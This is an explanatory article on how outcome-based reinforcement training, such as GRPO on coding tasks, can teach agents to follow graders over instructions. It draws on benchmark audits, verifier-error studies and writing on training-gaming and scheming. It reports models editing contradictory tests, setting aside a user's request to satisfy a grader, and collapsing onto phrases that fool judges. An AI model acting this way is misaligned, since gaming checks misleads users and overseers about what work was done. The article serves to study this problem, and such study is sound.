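# Why outcome-based reinforcement training teaches agents to treat graders as authoritative

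## What outcome-based training rewards, and the argument built on it

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by having a program or another model score the result of each whole attempt at a task, then making high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, whereas in earlier stages of training it learns to imitate existing text. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics, programming and long computer tasks, where checking a result is easier than describing how to reach it. A related term, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), is narrower. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that "outcome-based" means the reward is given for the finished attempt, while RLVR also requires the reward to come from a deterministic or auditable check,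 such as a compiler or a unit test.

The grader is whatever produces the score. The person who wants the work done gives a written instruction, and the grader can reward something different from what it asks for. According to an argument that dates back to 2022, this kind of training favours models that treat the instruction as a clue to what the grader will reward, and that follow the grader when the two conflict.

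### One training step

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. In the typical set-up used in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a general prompt tells the model to act as a software engineer. The prompt is followed by the text of one issue from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report its faults. The agent looks through the code, makes changes and may run the project's own tests. It then uses another tool to submit its set of changes, called a patch. Submission ends the attempt and starts a second suite of tests, which the developers have held back.

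Those tests usually come from the project's history. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, collects issues together with the code changes that programmers made in response. From each pair it extracts tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, as well as tests that pass on both, which guard against new damage. *SWE-Master* (2026), a published recipe for training a coding agent, scores a submitted patch 1 if it passes every test of both kinds and 0 otherwise.

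Each training step in *SWE-Master* uses 32 issues. The model makes four attempts, called rollouts, at each issue, and each rollout can last up to 150 turns. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words at random from a probability distribution. A grader scores every rollout, and the algorithm compares the scores for the same issue. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make better rollouts more probable and worse ones less probable. In this basic form of the method, the model never receives its score as input, so the score affects it only through the change in weights.

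*SWE-Master* describes a case where training followed the score even though the score missed correct work. Early in training, about 20 percent of rollouts ran out of time or turns before the agent submitted anything, and all of these received a reward of 0. When the developers later tested the patches left in the repository, about 24 percent of them resolved the issue, but the update had pushed the model away from that work. The developers then forced a submission when time or turns ran out and gave half the normal reward if the patch passed.

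### Where the instruction enters

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces $y$ after reading $x$. The function $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. Let $T$ stand for the tests attached to the task and $R_T(y)$ for the score. Training tries to raise the expected score, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights:

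$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R_T(y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, commonly the average score on the same task. The second factor is the change in weights that would make this rollout more probable after this prompt. The first factor sets the size and sign of that change, so the update makes the rollout more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below.

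The instruction $x$ appears only in the policy, where it affects which rollouts are likely. The score comes from running the tests $T$ on the files the rollout leaves behind. If a developer replaces the issue with a vaguer or false description but leaves the tests unchanged, every possible final state of the code earns the same score as before.

Some graders do read the instruction. When a language-model judge receives the request together with the answer, the wording of the request can change the score, but only through the judge's interpretation. If the judge misreads the request, the misreading affects $R$ just as a correct reading would.

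Instructions still matter in training. When programmers wrote the tests to check a fix for the fault described in the issue, fixing that fault is by far the most reliable way to pass, so the gradient strengthens the habit of reading issues carefully and doing what they describe. Passing the tests conflicts with following the issue only on tasks where the two call for different things.

### A worked update

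The algorithm in widest use for such agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) calls it a dominant approach, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm gives rollout $i$ an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

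which takes the place of $R_T(y) - b$ in the gradient. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the rollout receives the same advantage.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) evaluates finished models on many tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. One task is to write a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For one input the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3, so no correct function can pass. The agent is told to put the specification first and leave the tests alone, but it can edit the test files.

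Suppose that a task of this kind slips into a training run, and that the grader runs the test files as the agent leaves them. (With a held-back suite, editing the visible tests would achieve nothing, and the agent would have to guess what the hidden ones demand.) Eight rollouts might turn out like this:

| Rollouts | What the agent does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Implements the issue as written and submits | 0 | −0.38 |
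| 1 | Implements the issue and reports that a test contradicts it | 0 | −0.38 |
| 1 | Edits the test and submits | 1 | +2.65 |

The mean score is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875}$, about 0.33. The edit therefore gets 0.875/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125/0.33, about −0.38. Most employers would prefer the rollout with the honest report to the other seven, but training discourages it as much as the six silent ones because the tests don't measure reporting.

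The exact figures depend on the formula. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the way of computing the standard deviation matters. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that computation gives +2.47 and −0.35. *SWE-Master* subtracts the average of the other rollouts and does not divide the result, which gives +1 and −0.14. *FC-SWE* (2026), another training method for software agents, has a GRPO baseline that uses the average and spread of the other rollouts, which gives +1 and about −0.4. All these versions make the edit more likely and the seven others less likely, and they all give the honest report the same figure as the silent failures.

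*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives a formula that shows how advantages change over many updates. If a share $p$ of rollouts on a task pass and scores are 0 or 1, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a pass and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure. A rare pass has a large advantage, so training strongly reinforces the first rollouts that pass by editing the test. Once half the rollouts edit the test, the advantages are +1 and −1. When seven in eight do, each edit gets only +0.38, and the one rollout that still follows the issue is strongly penalized, with an advantage of −2.65.

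Outcome-based training cannot amplify behavior that never occurs. If all eight rollouts follow the issue, they all score 0, so every score equals the mean and the task contributes nothing to the update. A model that edits tests in one attempt out of a hundred has about an 8 percent chance of doing so at least once in a group of eight. The model's starting habits therefore matter a good deal, as does the number of times it encounters such tasks.

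*Goldilocks RL* (2026) contains a derivation that makes the direction of the push plainer. For scores of 0 and 1, the average GRPO update on a task is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{pass}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{fail}]\,\big),$$

where $S$ is the change in weights that would make a given rollout more probable. What passing and failing rollouts have in common, such as opening the right files, tends to cancel. What remains is whatever distinguishes the passes from the failures. On most tasks that is competence. On the task in the table it is willingness to edit the test.

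Many versions of GRPO add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving far from a reference model. Mroueh solved an idealised form of this problem exactly. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every passing rollout by one factor and that of every failing rollout by a smaller one, so a real repair and a clever evasion gain in the same proportion if both pass. The penalty limits how much passing rollouts gain. With $\beta = 1$, the pass rate in Mroueh's recursion rises from one in eight and settles at about 0.51, and with weaker penalties it settles higher. *SWE-Master* drops the penalty so that the model can optimise more aggressively for the score.

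### What it means for a grader to be authoritative

A conflict case is a task in which the action the instruction requests is not the one that scores highest. Whatever determines the agent's choice in such a case is what it treats as authoritative. This is the grader if the agent takes the action it expects the grader to reward, and the instruction if the agent does what was requested even though another action would score higher. When the requested action also scores highest, both kinds of agent behave alike, so those tasks don't show which one an agent treats as authoritative.

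*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives the simplest example. A user asks for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a model from late in a training run explicitly sets the user's request aside in order to satisfy the grader.

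Calling a grader authoritative in this sense describes how the agent behaves, whatever its motive. It is also a matter of degree. Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76 percent of one set of their impossible software tasks, which it could do only by violating the specification. On a set of shorter puzzles of the same design, it passed 2.9 percent. The prompt's wording also made a large difference. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92 percent under a loose prompt to 1 percent under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

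On software tasks with contradictory tests, the researchers also let models flag the problem for a human, which ended the attempt. With this option, GPT-5's rate of violations fell from 54 to 9 percent, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Results like these fit poorly with the view that models follow the grader regardless of what they read. But they cannot show why a model edits a test. It may expect a reward, or it may assume that a user who supplies tests wants them to pass.

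### The argument in five steps

The argument that outcome-based training makes graders authoritative runs as follows.

1. The reward in training depends on the grade alone.
2. The grade and the instruction sometimes diverge.
3. The agent can partly predict when they diverge, and in which direction.
4. Training strengthens policies that make use of this prediction.
5. The resulting disposition carries over to other tasks and survives later training.

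The first step is true by definition if "grade" covers everything that goes into the score, including adjustments such as *SWE-Master*'s half reward for late work. The other four steps are factual claims, and the following sections test them.

Few people would deny the second step, though how much it matters depends on how often divergence occurs. Mroueh reports a common view that verifiable rewards are less open to exploitation than scores from models trained on human preferences, but also cites work in which exploitation appeared when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak. Developers work to close gaps. *GLM-5* added requirements to the descriptions of its training tasks so that a faithful implementation would agree with the tests. This would hardly have been necessary if the original issues had always determined what the tests required. *SWE-Master* blocks the commands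 that would let the agent look up the historical fix.

For the third step, the agent needs evidence about the grader, which can come from visible tests, the prompt or long experience of similar tasks. The instruction is part of that evidence, and the agent can draw only probable conclusions from it.

The fourth step requires that the agent produce the higher-scoring behaviour during training, since training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. The possible gain is also limited. If two tasks in a hundred are conflict cases, an agent that always follows the instruction loses at most two points of average score. An agent that watches for conflicts loses some of that gain whenever it wrongly suspects one and abandons a correct solution. However, GRPO compares rollouts within a single task, so a conflict case, when one occurs, changes the weights as much as an ordinary task with the same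 pass rate.

The fifth step matters most in practice but has the least support from the training equations. The equations describe how the probability of rollouts changes on the training tasks. What a model then does for a user who has no test suite depends on how neural networks generalise, which cannot be determined by calculating with advantages.

### Where the argument comes from

The best-known early version of the argument is in Cotra's (2022) *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which describes an imaginary company that trains one powerful model on many tasks using human feedback and other measures of performance. Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, and a model that understands these mistakes can sometimes get more reward by telling the evaluators what they want to hear. Cotra concluded that training would push the model towards "playing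 the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators while "intentionally and knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that conflicts with maximizing reward".

That essay's central argument is that straightforward honesty and obedience can at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if the training data contain no situation where the model could see that dishonesty would score higher. Even if they tie, the model could learn either strategy. Some people who discussed the argument with Cotra replied that a network might learn honest strategies despite a slightly lower score, because they might be simpler or more natural to learn. Cotra was unpersuaded, arguing that it is risky to count on a training method being strong enough to produce a very capable model but too weak to find a salient strategy that scores better. The reply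 is stronger when conflicts between honesty and score are rare and hard to spot than in Cotra's scenario, where the model understands its evaluators' errors better than they do.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tightened the definition. A "training-gamer" understands the process that trains it and aims to do well according to some part of that process, like an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. The engineer may want the reviews for their own sake or for the raise that follows, and Carlsmith likewise distinguished terminal from instrumental training-gaming. On this definition, a model can be a training-gamer even if its aim never conflicts with what its developers want, whereas grader authority can be observed only where there is a conflict.

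Both works were conjectures about future systems, and Cotra had mainly human evaluators in mind. By 2026, test suites and other automatic checkers had taken over much of the grading, and researchers could examine models from successive stages of a real training run. That July, Højmark and colleagues hypothesised that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main driver of reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They argue that attending to the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function, so training with many different graders favours learning it as a single strategy. They treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of task, since a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. If the hypothesis is right, models should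 become more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader as training proceeds, and the researchers report such a rise over a training run of OpenAI's o3.

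## How much an instruction tells an agent about its grade

When an agent's score comes from running tests, the instruction has no direct effect on the score. It helps the agent score well only by helping it predict what the tests will accept. Other things the agent can see, such as a test file, may also help it predict this. If only the score counted, how closely the agent should follow the instruction would therefore depend on how good the instruction is as evidence of what the tests will accept.

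### The policy that earns the most

Consider an agent that has finished looking through the code and must settle on an action $a$. It might repair a function as the issue describes, or edit a test. It has read the instruction $x$ and made other observations $o$, which include the code, any visible tests and the output of commands. It does not know the full set of tests $T$ that will produce the score. Over all the tasks in training, its expected score is

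$$J(\pi)=\sum_{x,\,o} P(x,o)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x,o)\;\mathbb{E}[R_T(a)\mid x,o].$$

Each pair $(x,o)$ contributes a separate term, and the policy can choose differently for each pair. The total is therefore highest when the policy picks, for every pair, the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^*(x,o)=\arg\max_a \sum_T P(T\mid x,o)\,R_T(a).$$

The instruction affects which action scores best only through $P(T\mid x,o)$, the probability that a given set of tests goes with the task, given everything the agent has read. If two instructions lead to the same probabilities, the same action scores best under both, however different their wording. Suppose a line in the prompt forbids editing the tests. The best-scoring policy ignores the line if the grader never checks for edits and the line gives no other hint about the grader, but follows it if tasks with that line usually come with a check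 for tampering.

Under the formula, the instruction can be strong evidence about the grade. If the instruction and the grader agree on every task, following the instruction is optimal. Even if they sometimes disagree, an agent can usually learn a lot about its grade from the instruction, because a large codebase allows countless changes and the issue rules out nearly all of them. The instruction may be weak evidence only for choosing among the few changes that remain.

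How much an agent can learn about its grade from an instruction also depends on what else it can see. An agent that could read the whole grading suite would learn nothing more about its score from the issue. When the suite is hidden, the issue may be the best evidence the agent has. When the grader checks whether the answer follows the instruction, following the instruction is nearly the same as satisfying the grader.

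### Inferring a hidden task

The same mathematics appears in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "task inference" for methods that try to identify which task the agent is facing. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat the task as a hidden part of the environment. The environment draws a task at random at the start of an episode and then keeps it fixed. The best policy can choose its next action using only the current state and the probability of each possible task given what the agent has observed so far.

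If the hidden task is a test suite, the formula for $a^*$ is the same result applied to a single choice. But the agents that Humplik and colleagues describe can observe rewards during an episode and revise their beliefs, while a coding agent usually acts before there is any score. It therefore has to infer the grader from the instruction, the files and whatever patterns it learned in earlier training. Humplik and colleagues also used the true identity of each training task to teach a separate network to recognise tasks, whereas ordinary outcome-based training gives the model only scores.

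*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network might learn this kind of inference without such help. Suppose training repeatedly draws tasks at random without identifying them to the network. A network with memory that achieves the lowest possible average loss will then behave as if it were updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. The researchers demonstrated this with a small network that predicted tosses of coins of unknown bias. After $n$ heads in $t$ tosses, the exact Bayesian probability of another head is $(n+1)/(t+2)$, so a perfect predictor needs to track only the numbers of heads and tails. Without being programmed to count, the network developed internal states that formed much the same grid of counts.

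Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best solution. Success depends on the network, the optimiser and the variety of tasks. Behaviour on inputs unlike those in training depends on how the network generalises. The formula for $a^*$ therefore describes the policy that perfect training on the score would produce, and a real coding model may fall well short of it.

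### Two clues that disagree

Suppose exactly one of two actions, A and B, will pass, and that before reading anything the agent has no reason to favour either. The instruction asks for A. Instructions like this one are nine times as common on tasks where the grader rewards A as on tasks where it rewards B. A visible test calls for B, and tests like it are 99 times as common where the grader rewards B. If the two clues are independent once the rewarded action is fixed, the odds multiply:

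$$\frac{P(\text{B passes})}{P(\text{A passes})}=\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{99}{1}=11.$$

The best-scoring choice is B, which passes with probability 11/12, or about 92 percent. Changing the strength of the test clue gives:

| Clue from the visible test | Combined odds | Best choice | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible test | 9 to 1 for A | A | 90% |
| 3 to 1 for B | 3 to 1 for A | A | 75% |
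| 99 to 1 for B | 11 to 1 for B | B | 92% |

In the first two rows, a policy that only maximizes the score does what the user asked. A more reliable instruction would also outweigh the strong test. If instructions of this kind were 199 times as common where the grader rewards A as where it doesn't, the odds would be about 2 to 1 for A.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a developer had a language model write the visible tests from the text of the issue, while a separate suite produces the score. A visible test that contradicts the issue is then probably that model's mistake and weak evidence about the grader, so 99 to 1 would be far too high. If the visible test is part of the grading suite and the agent can't alter it, an action that fails the test can't pass, and no instruction could outweigh it. An agent can often tell which situation it is in from the project's layout, which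 is one reason experience with many similar tasks helps.

### What tracking the grader is worth

Let $c$ be the share of tasks on which the instruction and the test clue point to different actions. Let $q$ be the share of those tasks on which the grader rewards the action the test clue points to. Assume that the agent can carry out either action and that exactly one of them passes. On these tasks an agent that always follows the instruction passes with frequency $1-q$, while an agent that always follows the test clue passes with frequency $q$. They act alike on all the others, so the gain from following the clue, per episode, is

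$$c\,[\,q-(1-q)\,]=c\,(2q-1).$$

An example like the coin toss above can check the formula. Suppose the instruction identifies the rewarded action on 90 percent of tasks and the test identifies it on 99 percent. The two disagree on 10.8 percent of tasks, and the test is right in about 92 percent of those cases. The formula gives a gain of 0.09, which is the difference between 0.99 and 0.90.

Smaller figures may be more realistic for software tasks. With $c$ at 5 percent and $q$ at 0.9, the gain is 0.04, or 40 extra passes per thousand tasks. The agent does better by departing from the instruction on 45 of those thousand tasks and worse on 5. Only the 45 are conflict cases as defined earlier, since on the others the grader rewards what the instruction asked for.

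The gain can also be negative. Projects accumulate outdated tests, and if visible tests that contradict the issue are usually out of date, $q$ may be only 0.3. An agent that followed them would then lose two passes per hundred tasks. False alarms also reduce reward. If an agent wrongly sees a disagreement and spoils a correct solution on four tasks in a hundred, it loses everything it gained in the example with $q$ at 0.9. The behaviour that training favours therefore depends on how often tasks and graders diverge, and on whether the agent can see any sign of the divergence.

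### What audits of coding benchmarks found

The best public evidence on divergence comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. SWE-bench takes issues from 12 open-source Python projects and grades an agent's patch with hidden tests, much as the GitHub-based training tasks described earlier do.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38.3 percent for an underspecified issue and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, the issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` argument, but the tests require a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read.

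OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks, counting those with other faults. The figure somewhat overstates the problem, because three people rated each task and OpenAI used the harshest rating. OpenAI described the filter as probably overzealous. It kept 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified.

Even the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Tests that required particular implementation details affected 35.5 percent of the 138, and tests for features the issue never mentioned affected 18.8 percent. About 82 tasks were flawed, which is 16 percent of the benchmark even if every task outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*,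 which describes how that research group runs the benchmark, gives a lower estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

The same audit implies that o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks without seeing the tests, so an issue and its codebase are usually enough for a capable model to pass. But some of that success may come from memory, since OpenAI found that all the frontier models it probed could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks.

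Most of the flaws in these two audits are omissions from the instruction rather than contradictions between the instruction and the grader. One task is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. Neither issue forbids what the tests require, so an agent that guessed the extra requirements would satisfy both the user and the grader.

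Such tasks still reward an agent for knowing more about the tests than the issue reveals. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and planned to implement it, noting that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model thus used knowledge outside $x$ to improve its estimate of $T$.

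Some instructions also contradict the grader outright. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer tasks, and estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Engineers counted 249 faulty tasks, and a more conservative process, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final judgment, counted 200. In one task, the prompt shows table of contents entries that begin with a single space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the format it was shown fails.

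*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes a starker case. In the Flipt project, an operator meant to check "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of". The developers later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark's tests come from the faulty version, so a correct implementation fails and a wrong one passes.

The most common problem in that audit was lenient tests. One task asks that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. The benchmark's creators had added lists of requirements to make up for vague issues, and these lists often include details that no test checks. OpenAI also found lenient tests. In 9.4 percent of tasks, the fault engineers cited most often was inadequate test coverage, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review.

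None of the overall figures can be used in place of $c$, because they combine incomplete issues, contradictory tests and tests that check too little. Separating graders that reject correct work from graders that accept wrong work helps show what each of these problems might do in training.

### Graders that reject correct work

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. Nearly every answer that rule-based mathematics checkers accept is right, but on average they recognise only 86 to 93 percent of right answers, and only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct. These were usually rejected because of differences in language, format or notation, so the same formula can get different scores depending on how it is written.

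When such errors strike at random, a short calculation shows their effect. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong response and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong response then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct response earns $1-\rho^-$. The difference is

$$J_v = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

As long as $J_v$ (not to be confused with the expected score $J$) is positive, correct work still earns more than wrong work, and the errors mainly slow learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, which makes $J_v$ equal to 0.2. The model still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent after training on clean rewards. When they reversed 50 percent, which makes $J_v$ zero, it learned nothing. The theory is incomplete, since a Llama model in the same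 study collapsed with only 30 percent of rewards reversed.

Random grading errors don't change which policy is best. If nothing in the instruction or the surroundings shows when the grader will be wrong, an agent can't exploit the grader's mistakes and does best by getting the task right. A training set could therefore have a high rate of mismatch and still offer no reward for tracking the grader. The argument about grader authority applies only if the errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on something about the task or the response that a model can learn.

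*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how systematic grading errors affect small models learning long sums. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could plant a specific fault in the grader and still measure true accuracy. One faulty grader rejected every answer written in English, although the questions were in English and the sample prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that got past the language detector. Training took longer, but accuracy rose for both models.

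A grader of this kind teaches the model to do the task and also to supply whatever else the grader requires. Guessing the name of a function that the tests import is a similar habit. This reward-tracking is fairly mild, since the user still gets correct work, though perhaps in an unexpected language. If the grader rejects every response to a class of questions, including correct ones, the model gets no useful signal from that class.

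The user loses more when the grader rejects correct work and accepts a particular wrong solution instead, as in the Flipt task. An agent can then pass only by departing from what the user asked for. If many tasks share a recognisable fault of this kind, the agent can learn when to do so.

### Graders that accept wrong work

A lenient grader can give an agent a reason to depart from the instruction even when correct work also passes, because an attempt at correct work may fail. Suppose an honest repair of a hard bug succeeds 40 percent of the time, while code written to satisfy the few cases in a visible test passes 95 percent of the time. The second choice has the higher expected score, although a successful repair would earn just as much. Leniency is therefore most likely to create a conflict on tasks that are difficult for the agent.

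Test suites and model judges can both accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Some language-model judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. When researchers trained a model against a judge that stock opening phrases could fool, 94 percent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

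Egashira and colleagues found that the same kind of leniency in a grader could reduce a model's accuracy slightly or almost completely. When a grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word but still got most sums right, though its accuracy levelled off below the level reached with clean training. When a grader accepted anything containing "python", the model began writing code it couldn't run and making up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

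Whether training collapsed depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it usually accompanied right answers. In a comparison of many three-token triggers, common ones that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse. Rare triggers of that kind usually died out because correct responses earned reward more often. A low error rate at the start gave little protection. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side. Restricting it to accept errors on only one side reduced its mistakes at first but made training worse, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

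Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors take over. They assume a fixed grader that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones, and they treat training as a smooth climb up the gradient of expected score. Let $p$ be the share of responses the grader accepts and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h}=p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+h\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

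Here $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in weight space that make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more probable. The second term in the brackets is never negative, and for given directions it grows with $h$, so errors that already earn reward tend to become a larger share of what the grader accepts. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. If it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks.

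This differs from Mroueh's idealised solution, described earlier, in which a genuine repair and an evasion gain in the same proportion if both pass. Gradient training need not preserve that proportion, because every response depends on the same weights. In a toy problem that Moya and colleagues simulated, the outcome depended on the initial share of errors among accepted responses. At 10 percent, correctness improved. At 30 percent it improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it declined from the beginning, while the score rose throughout.

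Their experiment with a language model is close to the situation this section began with. The prompt gives rules for replacing the digits in a sequence, along with a hint. The hint contains errors, but its last two digits are correct, and the grader checks only those two. A response can pass by applying the rules or by copying the hint, and copying is much easier. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The model was very small, and the researchers had first fine-tuned it on a mixture in which 30 percent of the examples were wrong answers that the grader accepts. The experiment therefore shows how strongly training can amplify a shortcut the model already takes, but not how often a model would find one by itself.

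Lenient tests don't always have this effect. Gupta and Joshi report that on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, lenient tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but hardly affected accuracy on held-out problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. A lenient test acts much like random noise when it has no recognisable shortcut that the model can repeat.

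### From benchmarks to training tasks

Companies keep most of their training tasks private, so audits of public benchmarks have to stand in for audits of those tasks. The training tasks may be worse than the benchmarks, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified received far more expert attention than a developer could give to a very large training set. They may also be better, because developers have strong reasons to repair tasks, as the makers of GLM-5 did by adding requirements to their descriptions, and can drop any task that causes trouble. But repairs can introduce new defects. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to close loopholes were defective and rejected the reference solution.

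A GRPO update draws only on tasks where some rollouts pass and others fail, so even an exact count of flawed tasks would not show how much they influence training. Many over-strict tasks are nearly impossible, so they would drop out. But as a model improves, it also stops learning from the sound tasks it has mastered. Flaws affected at least 16 percent of SWE-bench Verified as a whole, but 59 percent of the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. If a training set has a similar pattern, flawed tasks that the model sometimes passes will supply a growing share of the signal late in training.

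Few studies have tested that possibility directly. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found audits of the graders used for agents, but no studies that trained agents with those graders to measure the effect of grading errors. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained any model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most concerned mathematics. A company can't answer the question from its training logs either. Moya and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the record of prompts, responses and scores has the same distribution whether all the accepted work is correct or some of it is wrong, so someone has to check the accepted work independently. In their small experiment, checking a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the updates brought correctness to 95 percent.

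## Which habits and motives this training strengthens

Training changes a pretrained model, which already has habits, in small steps, rather than searching every possible policy for the one that always takes the best-scoring action, $a^*$. The result therefore depends on the starting model and the length of the run as well as on the reward.

Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026), from a safety research group, contains a simple example. An agent can attempt a task honestly, which works 80 percent of the time, use a hack that always works, or do something useless. An adjustable number for each option $i$ sets its probability $\pi_i$, and gradient ascent changes that number at the rate

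$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the option's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over everything the agent currently does. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the agent learns only from options it tries.

Suppose the agent starts out working honestly half the time and hacking 1 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.41. Honest work gets a push of $0.5\times0.39$, or 0.195, while the hack gets $0.01\times0.59$, or about 0.006. Honest work therefore spreads first, although the hack has a higher reward. Once the agent works honestly 99 percent of the time and hacks 1 percent of the time, the average is 0.802. Honest attempts now score slightly below average, and the hack starts to gain on them, but with a push of only 0.002. In this idealised model, the hack always becomes dominant eventually, but a real run may stop long before that. When Geodesic simulated training with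 small samples, some runs from the same starting point ended very differently, depending on what the agent happened to try in the first few steps.

### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply similar reasoning to what happens inside a model. They use the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation in the network that affects the model's actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. When a pattern causes an action that scores well, training makes the action more likely and so gives the pattern more influence.

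A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions the model believes will lead to some result X. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to predict behaviour, and they don't claim a network has a separate component for wanting things.

One way to estimate how strongly training favours a motivation is to draw a graph of causes and effects. An example graph runs from the agent's actions, through passed tests and the score from a reward model, to the reward and then to influence over the deployed model. Training favours a motivation to pursue something if pursuing it also raises the reward that training uses. For example, a model might be motivated to get a high number in the log file where the developers record rewards. If its best option is to pass the tests, training favours it as much as a model motivated by the reward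 itself. If it can edit the log without affecting the actual reward, training does not favour it for doing so.

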